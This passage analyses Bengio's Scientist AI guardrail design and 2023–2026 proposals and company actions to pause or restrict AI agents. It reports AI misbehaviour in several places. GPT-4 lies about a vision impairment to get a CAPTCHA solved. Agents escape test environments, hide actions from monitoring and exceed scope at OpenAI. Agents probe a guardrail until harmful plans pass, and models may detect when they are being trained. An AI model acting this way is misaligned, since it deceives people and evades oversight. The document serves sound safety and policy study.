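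Under this rule, a company may not even release two versions and keep the one with more accurate forecasts or happier customers. Developers may use later events only as ordinary records in a new dataset for a new training run.

A formal version of the rule uses symmetry. For example, a counter might move left or right along a line, with published forecasts shifting the odds. A system steering the counter to +5 would favour steps to the right when it is below 5 and steps to the left when it is above 5. If left and right were swapped, the same system would steer it to −5. If training treats these mirror images alike, it can't single out +5. It could still favour 0, which is its own mirror image, so the protection depends on how many such symmetries the world has. The team admits that outsiders would find this property hard to test.

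### The safety result and its assumptions

Even with a perfect objective, real training stops short of a perfect score, and the worry is that it stops at a predictor that happens to be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind a guardrail raises the odds of some specified harm by more than a set amount, compared with giving no answers at all. They sort all possible predictors into bands with similar training scores and prove that, at every step of training,

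chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the settings are random. *C* is the most that training can multiply that share within a band. If one predictor in a billion is dangerous and training makes them up to 1,000 times more common, the chance of getting a dangerous one is at most one in a million. If training makes them up to a billion times more common, the bound is 100%, which is uninformative.

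The argument as a whole rests on these assumptions:

| Assumption | What it supports |
|---|---|
| The designers fix the harm, the acceptable risk and the width of the bands | The proof |
| Some finite *C* holds for every band at every training step | The proof |
| Training never reaches a kind of predictor that had no chance of appearing at the start | The proof |
| The harm requires many coordinated errors, or very large ones | A small *R* |
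| Training has no signal based on the consequences of answers | A small *C* |
| *J* has the ideal posterior as its only best solution and gives enough weight to questions about harm | A small *R* and *C* |
| Nobody has chosen the prior or the data to steer events | A safe target |
| The data are correctly labelled as facts or claims | A safe target |
| A guardrail using the ideal posterior would keep total risk within the limit | A safe target |
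| Withholding an answer is the cautious choice | Safe use |
| The scaffold follows explicit, audited rules | Safe use |

The result covers one predictor, not several interacting ones. It also measures risk by its expectation under the ideal posterior, so a hazard that isn't evident from the data doesn't count. It doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or questions designed to fool the predictor.

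The proof takes only a few lines given its assumptions, so the result depends almost entirely on *C* and *R*. Nobody can calculate either in practice. Researchers could show that a claimed value of *R* is too low by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but failing to find any wouldn't prove the value right.

To illustrate why *R* should be small, the team imagines a predictor screening a mental-health chatbot. Harming 100 users might require 100 wrong safety judgements for each, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of predictors made each error, independently, only one in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make them all. But a neural network's errors are rarely independent. Suppose 1% of predictors underrate the harm of any reply that sounds warm and sympathetic. That one flaw could produce most of the 10,000 errors, and the share of predictors making them all would be closer to 1%. The team says the theorem doesn't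 assume independence and concedes that the argument weakens if harmful errors tend to coincide with common ones. This seems to be the argument's weakest point, since neural networks are useful because they learn general patterns.

The team offers a simpler result that does not depend on *C* being small. As computing power grows, the predictor approaches the ideal posterior, so if a guardrail using that posterior is safe, the real one will eventually be safe too. This does not guarantee that the real guardrail is safe at any particular level of computing power.

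### Objections about hidden planners and hidden knowledge

A capable network might develop a planner that nobody asked for. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a planner would have to show up in the predictor's stated reasons or keep many safety judgements wrong in a coordinated way. They argue that such coordinated errors are rare and that training does not particularly favour them. Whether the objection holds therefore still depends on *C* and *R*.

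Critics of safety arguments based on honesty also point to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to make sure that a model's answers reflect what it has learned internally. The design partly addresses this by having the Explainer put reasons into words and the predictor check each one. The team accepts that some internal knowledge may never be expressible this way. In 2011, Tallinn complained that Karnofsky's prediction function was a rug with every problem hidden under it. The 2026 paper lists the problems, but several remain unsolved.

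### Would something more active outcompete it?

Bengio and colleagues divide the work between a predictor and a scaffold. This is their answer to the objection that a system that only predicts will lose to agents, because useful AI has to search, run code and adapt. The scaffold can search databases, run simulations and call other programs while the predictor stays honest. If someone asks whether a bridge will survive a flood, for example, the scaffold looks up the bridge's design, runs a simulation and gives the results to the predictor, which estimates the chance of collapse.

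They allow the scaffold to use other programs only to make the current answer more accurate. New documents must first go through the labelling process, and training on the results must not teach the predictor to influence the world through its requests. If developers train a component to choose which programs to call, they should judge it by how much it improves the score on *J*.

Their main caveat is that the safety argument no longer applies if developers train the predictor on feedback from its own actions, which would again push it to choose answers for their effects.

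That is a serious commercial problem, because language-model agents became reliable partly through such training. The owner of a slow Scientist AI system could take the same shortcut and would face the same economic pressure to do so. The reply shows that a disinterested predictor can be part of an active system, but not that the system would keep up with rivals trained to act. The reply also leaves the design of a full agent for later work.

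### Is the combined system still a tool?

A tool leaves every action to people, so the answer depends on the scaffold.

| What the scaffold does | Kind of system |
|---|---|
| Shows a person the probability and the reasons | Tool |
| Searches and runs simulations, then answers | Tool, if the searches do nothing else |
| Screens another AI's proposals and carries out those that pass | Agent |
| Receives a goal, then finds and carries out a plan | Agent |

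Karnofsky had already allowed tools a few simple, safe ways of getting data. The last row takes little more code than Tallinn's "master program":

```
repeat until GOAL comes true:
    list possible ACTIONS
    for each ACTION, ask the predictor for the chance of GOAL
    carry out the ACTION with the highest chance
```

*AI Safety* describes Scientist AI similarly, with a scaffold that receives the goal, makes a plan and proposes actions. Bengio and colleagues say the whole system may be an agent even if the predictor isn't.

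Such an agent would have one advantage over current ones, because people could read its goal in its code. But with nothing to stop it, a loop told to end human suffering could carry out the plan to kill everyone. The danger would then come from stated goals instead of hidden ones, and the danger of stated goals is the problem the Singularity Institute started with.

The scaffold guards against harmful plans by having the predictor check them against a definition of harm. The authors concede that a definition able to withstand a determined search for loopholes would arguably solve the whole problem of aligning AI. They say theirs needn't be perfect, because it affects only the guardrail and the safety analysis. That is reasonable for a system that answers questions, but much less reassuring if a planner is searching for anything the guardrail will let through.

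### A guardrail for other people's agents

Bengio's most immediate use for the predictor is to check actions that other AIs propose. Suppose a hospital's agent has to free up disk space and proposes deleting a folder of old backups. The guardrail uses the predictor to estimate how likely this is to destroy the only copy of a patient's records. The estimate is 2% and the hospital's limit is 1%, so the guardrail blocks the command. The agent then proposes compressing the folder, which carries a 0.1% risk, and the guardrail allows it.

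The 2026 rule differs slightly in that it counts only the risk a proposal adds. It compares the log-odds of harm, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), with and without the proposal. If the records have a 0.1% chance of being lost anyway, a proposal that raises the chance to 2% adds 3.0 to the log-odds. If the chance is already 1.9%, raising it to 2% adds only about 0.05. A limit of 1 would therefore block the deletion in the first hospital and allow it in the second.

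Limiting the risk of each action doesn't limit the total risk. If an agent takes 100 actions, each with an independent 0.9% risk of disaster, every action passes a 1% limit, but the chance of at least one disaster is about 60%. Bengio and colleagues recognise this and suggest a total risk budget for the whole deployment, though they leave the details to future work.

Agents may also find the guardrail's mistakes. If the guardrail wrongly passes one harmful plan in 1,000, an agent that tries 1,000 independent variations has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Even an agent with no malicious intent could do this by trying until something works, as agents trained to complete tasks tend to do.

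Still, a guardrail can check more actions than people can approve. Software could have checked every command in OpenAI's July 2026 test. It would have needed to distinguish Hugging Face from the targets the agents were supposed to hack, which seems feasible.

Bengio has said that the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. Checking will therefore be expensive, and it could roughly double the computing bill if the guardrail is also about as large as the agent and checks every step.

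The guardrail also doesn't reduce the risk from an agent whose owner doesn't install it. Suppose ten developers each have an agent with an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the guardrail cuts that chance to 0.5% for each agent that has it.

| Who installs the guardrail | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 40% |
| Five of the ten | 25% |
| Nine of the ten | 9% |
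| All ten | 5% |
| Nine of the ten, and the last agent has a 30% risk | 33% |

The last row repeats the argument that others will build agents anyway. Developers who would install a guardrail voluntarily are probably the more careful ones, so the most dangerous agents may be the last to get one. Bengio and colleagues warned in 2025 that some people might deliberately release self-preserving AI, for profit or because they want it to replace humanity. In another talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio (2025) called for regulation alongside monitoring. Regulation could make guardrails a legal duty.

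A stolen or published copy of the predictor would also help anyone building an agent, including people who don't want a guardrail, because an accurate model of what each action leads to is most of what a planner needs. Bengio himself hopes eventually to design safe agents on the same foundation, and the 2025 paper lists helping researchers build superintelligent AI more safely as one of Scientist AI's three main uses, alongside science and guardrails.

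### LawZero's money and what it has built

LawZero started with $30 million and more than a dozen researchers, according to TRT World. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a Canadian article from November 2026, says $40 million, probably the same sum in Canadian dollars. LawZero's backers include Tallinn, who argued in 2011 that a powerful predictor was unlikely to stay harmless.

The Gates Foundation gave LawZero a grant in August 2025, and in July 2026 LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chip maker NVIDIA. In September, Canada and Germany promised up to C$300 million, about seven times what LawZero started with. TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*, a Polish news report, puts Canada's share at C$150 million and Germany's at €100 million. The money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and computing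 infrastructure in Canada. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* notes that LawZero chose to be a nonprofit to insulate itself from market and government pressure.

The published results are mostly theory. An experiment that LawZero lists among its research tested existing Llama, Olmo and Qwen models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, not Scientist AI. The researchers disturbed a model's internal signals during one sentence and asked it which sentence that was. All the models could easily tell, often with perfect accuracy. Some of these disturbances resemble techniques that developers use in training, so a model might be able to detect when it is being trained, which matters for safety.

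The 2026 paper reports no trained predictor and no experiments. It states what the labelling process must achieve but gives no finished algorithm, and it requires an objective with the right properties without showing that anyone can train a large model on it. The authors argue that a Scientist AI could in principle match a language model using the same data and computing power, but they haven't tested this. The design also requires training from scratch, since a model that starts as an ordinary language model might keep the human drives it has learned to imitate, though the authors suggest adapting an existing model as an experiment.

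LawZero plans to compare Scientist AI with leading language models. Its job advertisement *Director, Evaluations* describes a team of eight to ten people, independent of the main research, who would run the same tests on both. The guardrail is also still a plan. In its September announcement, LawZero (2026) said only that it expected Scientist AI to provide guardrails for today's leading models. To do that at the level Bengio thinks necessary, LawZero would have to train a predictor as capable as the agents those models power.

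## Proposals to stop everyone at tools, 2023–2026

If a tool-only policy fails because other builders can still make agents, the obvious answer is to restrict them too. Muehlhauser thought this practically impossible in 2012, when AI research seemed to need only a few computers. By 2023 the leading models needed thousands of specialised chips that very few companies could make, and Aguirre published the first version of a plan to restrict all builders by controlling those chips. His March 2025 revision, *Keep the Future Human*, sets out which systems to forbid, which to build instead, and how to enforce the rules.

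### What Aguirre would forbid

Aguirre thinks the worst dangers come from systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence, so he doesn't object to every agent. He would regulate a system by how many of the three it is strong in. Strong autonomy means that it can carry out many-step tasks without much human oversight, "or can easily be made to" do so. Strong generality means that it can handle tasks nobody trained it for, and strong intelligence means that it matches human experts at what it does best.

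| Strong in | Example | Needed before training | Needed before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | A spam filter | Nothing | Nothing |
| One | A self-driving car; GPT-4; AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on the use |
| Two | MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program | Registration | A safety case and independent audits |
| All three | Full AGI | Government approval of a safety plan | Guaranteed limits on the risk, and an off switch that nobody can remove |
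| Any, above the computing limits | Superintelligence | Forbidden | Forbidden |

A safety case is a developer's written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The plan bans outright only systems that exceed the computing limits. Full AGI within those limits would need a guarantee that no developer can give yet, and Aguirre hopes companies will not build it until they can.

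His definition of Tool AI also covers narrow agents that people can control, and collections of models and ordinary programs much like Drexler's services. He wants people to make the important decisions. If a system acts by itself, he wants its developers to estimate the probability that it will exceed its limits and justify the estimate, as engineers in other safety-critical fields do. The best justification would be a mathematical proof, for example that a person can always shut the program down, but such proofs work today only for short programs and simple properties.

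### The limits in figures

The limits are measured in FLOP, which are single additions or multiplications. The total computation used to produce any AI output, including all the training behind it, could not exceed 10²⁷ FLOP. That is about 50 times what OpenAI used to train GPT-4, and more than anyone had used for a model by March 2025. A government that adopted this limit now would first have to find out whether existing models already exceed it. Developers would have to report anything above 10²⁵ FLOP to a regulator.

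The count includes the computing used to produce a model's training data. Otherwise, a company could get around the rule by training in stages. Suppose a company trains a large model with 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP and has it write examples for a smaller one, which takes another 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The smaller model counts as 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP and is illegal, although its own training was well within the limit.

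A second limit caps the speed at which a system runs at 10²⁰ FLOP per second. By Aguirre's estimates, the original GPT-4 needed about 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second to write as fast as a person thinks, so the limit would allow about 33,000 copies working together. OpenAI's o3 needed closer to 10²⁰ to solve visual puzzles at human speed. The limit would therefore slow down a system that reasons at great length, but not a large group of systems that each use little compute. If the 1,200 agents in OpenAI's July 2026 test had each needed as little compute as GPT-4, together they would have used less than 4% of the limit.

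Aguirre also proposes strict liability for harm caused by systems strong in all three properties. Under ordinary negligence law, a patient whose records an AI deletes has to show that somebody was careless. Under strict liability, she would only have to show that the system did the damage. She could claim the full amount from any company that built or hosted it, and the companies could settle their shares afterwards. Executives would be personally liable for gross negligence and could face criminal charges in the worst cases. Ordinary liability would still apply to systems that are weak, narrow, passive or provably controllable, or that stay at or below a tenth of the computing limits.

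This liability would push developers toward tools, but a company can't lose more than it owns, so a firm worth $50 billion loses the same amount whether its agent causes $50 billion of harm or fifty times that. Nobody would be left to sue after human extinction. Aguirre accepts that liability is the wrong way to prevent the largest risks. He wants it because legislators could clarify it quickly, whereas the European Union's AI Act entered into force about three and a half years after it was proposed. He also wants judges to be able to halt a dangerous project before it does harm.

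Under the plan, the US government would first ask every company that operates in the country or uses American chips to stop training runs above the limit. It would say that it might lift the pause if other countries didn't follow. Within about a year, it would require companies to register large runs and build security features into the chips. The United States, China and any other country that makes advanced chips would then negotiate a treaty and set up an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Members would deny advanced hardware to countries that stayed out. The agency could lower the limits as methods improved, or raise them if somebody proved that larger systems were safe.

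### How MIRI came to support a halt

In 2013 Yudkowsky still described MIRI's mission as making a safe AI itself if nobody else would. In a March 2023 article in *Time*, he called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs. In January 2024 MIRI told its supporters that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and that the institute would now put policy and public communication first.

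MIRI's current proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025), from its Technical Governance Team. It describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt dangerous advances but keep today's safe applications available. Because the members don't trust each other, much of the proposal is about verification. The agreement would limit the scale of training, track AI chips and check their use. Abecassis compares the arrangement to a military alliance between former enemies who face the same urgent threat.

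MIRI's *Summary* (2026) argues for stopping everyone on the grounds that catastrophe is likely if "anyone, anywhere" builds a superhuman AI with present methods. Muehlhauser had worried about a reckless seventh team, but MIRI now expects that even a team as careful as his first six would probably fail if it tried to build a superhuman AI. On this view, no team has a case for getting there first.

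MIRI's book If Anyone Builds It doesn't present tools as an easy way out either. It says developers can't make a trained AI turn out to be a docile tool just by wanting one. One of its examples is GPT-4, which needed a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. GPT-4 reasoned that it shouldn't reveal that it was an AI, and told the person it had a vision impairment.

The agreement also forbids some research, which Aguirre's computing limits don't. This makes sense because better methods let people do more with the same chips, but research is much harder to detect than a data center. Scher and colleagues think their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but that new capabilities or methods could weaken it and the political will doesn't exist yet.

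Neither proposal would turn existing agents back into tools. Both set their strictest limits on how capable a system may become, so a company could keep selling many of its current agents.

### Could anyone enforce the limits?

**Finding a large training run** is the easiest part. Using 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days requires about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second. That is the full output of about 116,000 NVIDIA H100 chips, and a developer would need more in practice because chips rarely run at full speed. Only ASML makes the machines that etch such chips, and TSMC manufactures most of the chips, so a few firms could tell regulators where nearly all of them went.

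The chips can also help with the checking. If a chip holds a secret key and returns a signed reply to a message within two milliseconds, it must be within 300 kilometres of the sender, because light travels only about 600 kilometres in that time. Regulators could issue each chip a small allowance of computing that would have to be renewed before the chip could do more. Aguirre says the relevant chips already have the hardware for a first version, though a robust one would need new designs.

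Tracking who owns a chip doesn't show who uses it, because owners can rent out computing power. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department had to restrict overseas data centres where Chinese organisations could do this kind of renting, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was ordering few of the chips it could still buy because it was trying to develop its own, though he thought it was many years behind. If China catches up, enforcing a limit will require its help as well as that of Western suppliers.

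**Telling a tool from an agent in law.** Aguirre defines a passive system as one with very little ability to act or complete long tasks without people, "even under modest modification". This test is sensible because adding a scaffold that lets a model act takes little work. But most capable chatbots would fail it because their developers have trained them to use other programs.

The test is also open to dispute. Aguirre lists GPT-4 as a system without strong autonomy, but a court would have had to decide whether the clumsy agent loops of 2023 were a modest modification that made it autonomous. The court might have had to reconsider six months later, after someone wrote a better loop.

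Aguirre admits it may be hard to create a very capable general system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He suggests models with deliberately weak planning, or oracles that avoid questions about what to do. Bengio's Scientist AI might qualify, though a short loop could turn it into an agent too.

**Preventing conversion.** Suppose a company trains a permitted model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, half the limit, and publishes its weights. Somebody downloads the model and turns it into an agent with another 10²⁴ FLOP of reinforcement learning that rewards completing tasks. Under Aguirre's accounting, this raises the total by only 0.2%, so the agent is still well within the limit. A hundred H100 chips could do the extra training in about four months, and his stricter hardware checks apply only to clusters at least ten times that size.

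The amount of extra training is hypothetical, and a good conversion might take far more, but the computing limit clearly does little to prevent conversion. To prevent it, the developer has to keep the weights private and monitor what customers do, which is why Aguirre opposes exempting open models from safety rules. He wants regulators to assume that people will remove any safeguard they can. Liability would deter a company with assets and a reputation more than an anonymous programmer.

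A fixed limit on computing becomes less useful as hardware and methods improve. Aguirre cites a study in which better hardware cut the cost of the same performance by about 30% a year. Better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of image recognition by a factor of 2.5 each year. The table is based on the assumptions that both trends apply to general AI and that a run at the limit initially costs $1 billion.

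| Years after the limit begins | FLOP needed for what took 10²⁷ at the start | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁷ | $1 billion |
| 3 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | $22 million |
| 5 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | $1.7 million |
| 10 | 1.0 × 10²³ | $3,000 |

If these trends held, a fixed limit would within five years allow systems that would originally have required computation about a hundred times over the limit. The agency could divide the limit by 2.5 each year, but it would then have to detect ever smaller runs. After five years, about 1,200 of the original chips could do in 100 days what had taken 116,000, and after ten years the rule would have to cover ordinary computers.

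Progress in image recognition may be a poor guide to progress in general AI, and a ban on some research might slow progress. Still, a computing limit looks like a temporary barrier that would gain several years. Aguirre also expects the limits to become harder to maintain within a decade, but thinks the time gained would be worthwhile.

### What people would give up

The first objection is that the world would lose the benefits of AGI. In a 2023 essay, Karl von Wendt argued that narrow AI could deliver most of them. One reader agreed and compared AGI to a stem cell, which can turn into any kind of tissue but is especially likely to cause cancer. The body keeps about one stem cell in reserve for every 150 million specialised cells, which do nearly all the work.

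Aguirre makes a similar case. AlphaFold used about a hundred-thousandth as much computing as GPT-4, and he argues that biologists with such tools can make great progress without an artificial biologist. He also quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought the models of the time could support 20 or 30 years of "incredible economic growth" even if nobody trained a bigger one.

These examples show that narrow AI can do a great deal, but they don't show that it can do nearly everything. AlphaFold had a clear question and many known answers to learn from. Many medical problems have neither, and working on them means choosing the question, running the trial and noticing what went wrong. People can do that with good tools, but more slowly, and Aguirre concedes that cures would take longer.

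He replies that the world can wait because almost everyone would still receive the benefits later, but people who die in the meantime would not. About 60 million people die each year, so about 600 million, or 7% of the world's population, would die during a ten-year delay. Even if AGI would have prevented all of those deaths, the delay would save more of the people alive today than it would lose if it cut the risk of extinction by more than about seven percentage points. If AGI would have prevented a tenth of the deaths, the threshold falls to about 0.7 points. People who think the risk is close to zero will still reject the delay, and they would be right to do so on their own assumptions.

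### Rivals abroad

The second objection is that if the United States stops, China will take the lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six or seven months behind American ones and estimates that the gap would be 13 or 14 months if they had no American work to follow. They can now train on the answers of American models, copy methods that others have tested, and learn from published research.

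Chinese companies have less to follow if American companies slow down. If American companies kept each new model private for six extra months, their rivals would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing would shrink the US lead, but ChinaTalk thinks they probably would not eliminate it, partly because China is short of chips. It concludes that the United States could regulate without waiting for an agreement.

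This is a good answer for a slowdown of a year or two. It's much weaker for a permanent stop, because a country that has been following the leader can still make progress on its own. China also has little reason to accept limits that are justified as preserving America's lead. Aguirre's and MIRI's proposals therefore both need a treaty eventually. Aguirre thinks governments could want one out of self-interest, because the country that wins a race to build an uncontrollable system would just be the first to lose control of it.

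### Who holds the switch

The third objection is that somebody would have to control the world's advanced computing. Aguirre admits that at the national level his plan "looks a lot like a nationalization of computation". A government that can renew or withhold a chip's allowance could favour its friends or shut down a rival. Rules against publishing powerful models would also leave the best ones with a few large companies.

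His main reply is that AGI would concentrate power far more, in the hands of whoever controlled it or in the system itself. He also suggests that chips could require permission from several authorities. If any three of five governments had to sign, for example, no single one could grant itself an exemption or switch off someone else's data centre. Regulators would receive figures on computing use but not the data or the models.

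Shared keys guard against one government acting alone, but not against three acting together, and they don't give ordinary people access to the best models. To widen access, Aguirre relies on separate reforms, such as publicly owned AI and assistants with a legal duty to put their users first. A country could adopt the computing limits without these reforms, and companies that benefited from the limits would have reason to prefer that.

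### What the companies did in 2026

No government had imposed limits like these by December 2026, so any restraint came from the developers. In February 2026, Anthropic narrowed its commitment to pause to cases where it had a significant lead over its competitors. This made the argument from other builders company policy. The rule is reasonable for one company, but if every developer adopted it, none would stop in a close race, because none would have a significant lead.

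In August, OpenAI briefly paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI cited the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that its Astra model might have reached OpenAI's "Critical" level of hacking ability. The company paused again in September after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access.

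The second pause lasted 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It covered reinforcement learning and the internal use of the most capable models, the stages that make and run agents. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their test environments, and some reached the live internet through previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI fixed those flaws and resumed training on 1 October, with internet access blocked.

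The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) that two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had found a flaw earlier in the year that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had repaired the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations hadn't verified this.

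In late September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done. This complaint is about an agent, since a system that only answers questions has much less scope to exceed. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, less than two months later (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026).

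Anthropic announced a longer delay on 30 November. It would postpone the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, although no incident had forced it to. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), dozens of engineers had already moved from improving the models to working on safety and security, and more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller research projects continued.

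These delays are short compared with the rate of progress. If the length of task that agents can finish doubles every 3.6 months, according to one November report, it grows by about 7% in 11 days and 30% in six weeks. The delays show that a leading developer can stop for a while without collapsing, but not that one would stop for years or that its competitors would wait.

### Letters, promises and agreements

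Company employees, executives and governments also proposed or agreed to wider measures.

| Measure | Limits agents? | Slows all development? | Adds oversight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* letter, July | No | No, but asks for the means to do so | Not by itself |
| Amodei's first essay, September | No | Proposes it | Yes, through outside evaluators |
| White House accord, September | No | No | Yes, but voluntary |
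| US–China dialogue, from September | Only in major military actions | No | Only warnings about incidents, once the channel works |
| Amodei's proposed law, November | Partly, by limiting how fast AI improves AI | Would do so if enacted | Yes |

In the letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI development. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. They said competition kept any one company or country from slowing down alone, and the world lacked the technical and legal means to slow down together. They agree with Muehlhauser's 2012 argument on both points, but their conclusion is the opposite of SI's old plan to finish first.

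In his September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei asked developers to admit outside evaluators and coordinate the pace of progress, and called for cooperation between countries. Of these, Anthropic committed only to admitting outside evaluators. The heads of the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Endorsing a slower pace commits a company to little unless someone specifies how much slower, and OpenAI resumed its training less than three weeks later.

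In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei concluded that voluntary measures weren't enough and that only a law would bind everyone. He proposed five principles for such a law. Companies would have to assess risks before training a model and before selling it. Government agencies or licensed auditors would test models and could block a release, and outside evaluators would work inside companies with the same access as employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists the other two as a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI without people, and general pacing of the leading models.

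The fourth principle comes closest to a limit on agents, but it would restrict only what they may do in AI research. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Amodei also has a commercial interest in the rules, because a large company can afford auditors more easily than a small one, and Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion in a stock-market listing 11 days before the essay appeared. Hours after the essay, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how much more intelligent than people an AI could become.

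The White House accord is less restrictive. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, met officials on 3 December to set deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December, each company is to have an internal safety team, an external auditor and a plan for controls that keep models from accessing other systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, they aim to have minimum standards and a board committee reviewing compliance. Good controls of this kind might have caught the July attack early. But the accord lets companies build any agent they like and doesn't bind developers who haven't signed.

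CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the United States and China agreed in late September to set up a channel for urgent AI incidents. Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected it to cover cases such as an agent breaking into websites in the other country. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. One former US official thought the September results might already be close to the most that US-China relations would allow.

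When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for cooperation to keep AI under human control. Trump said that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI and wouldn't allow it, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. Trump's position rules out a treaty like Aguirre's or MIRI's as long as he holds it.

Bessent reported one agreement from the meeting that does concern agents. He said both presidents accepted that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, and that AI shouldn't be autonomous in such operations. This is the closest the two governments have come to a tool-only rule, but it covers only one use, and so far only one side has described it. AsiaOne mentions no way to verify it. A commander who approves an attack once and then leaves thousands of smaller decisions to machines would arguably comply.
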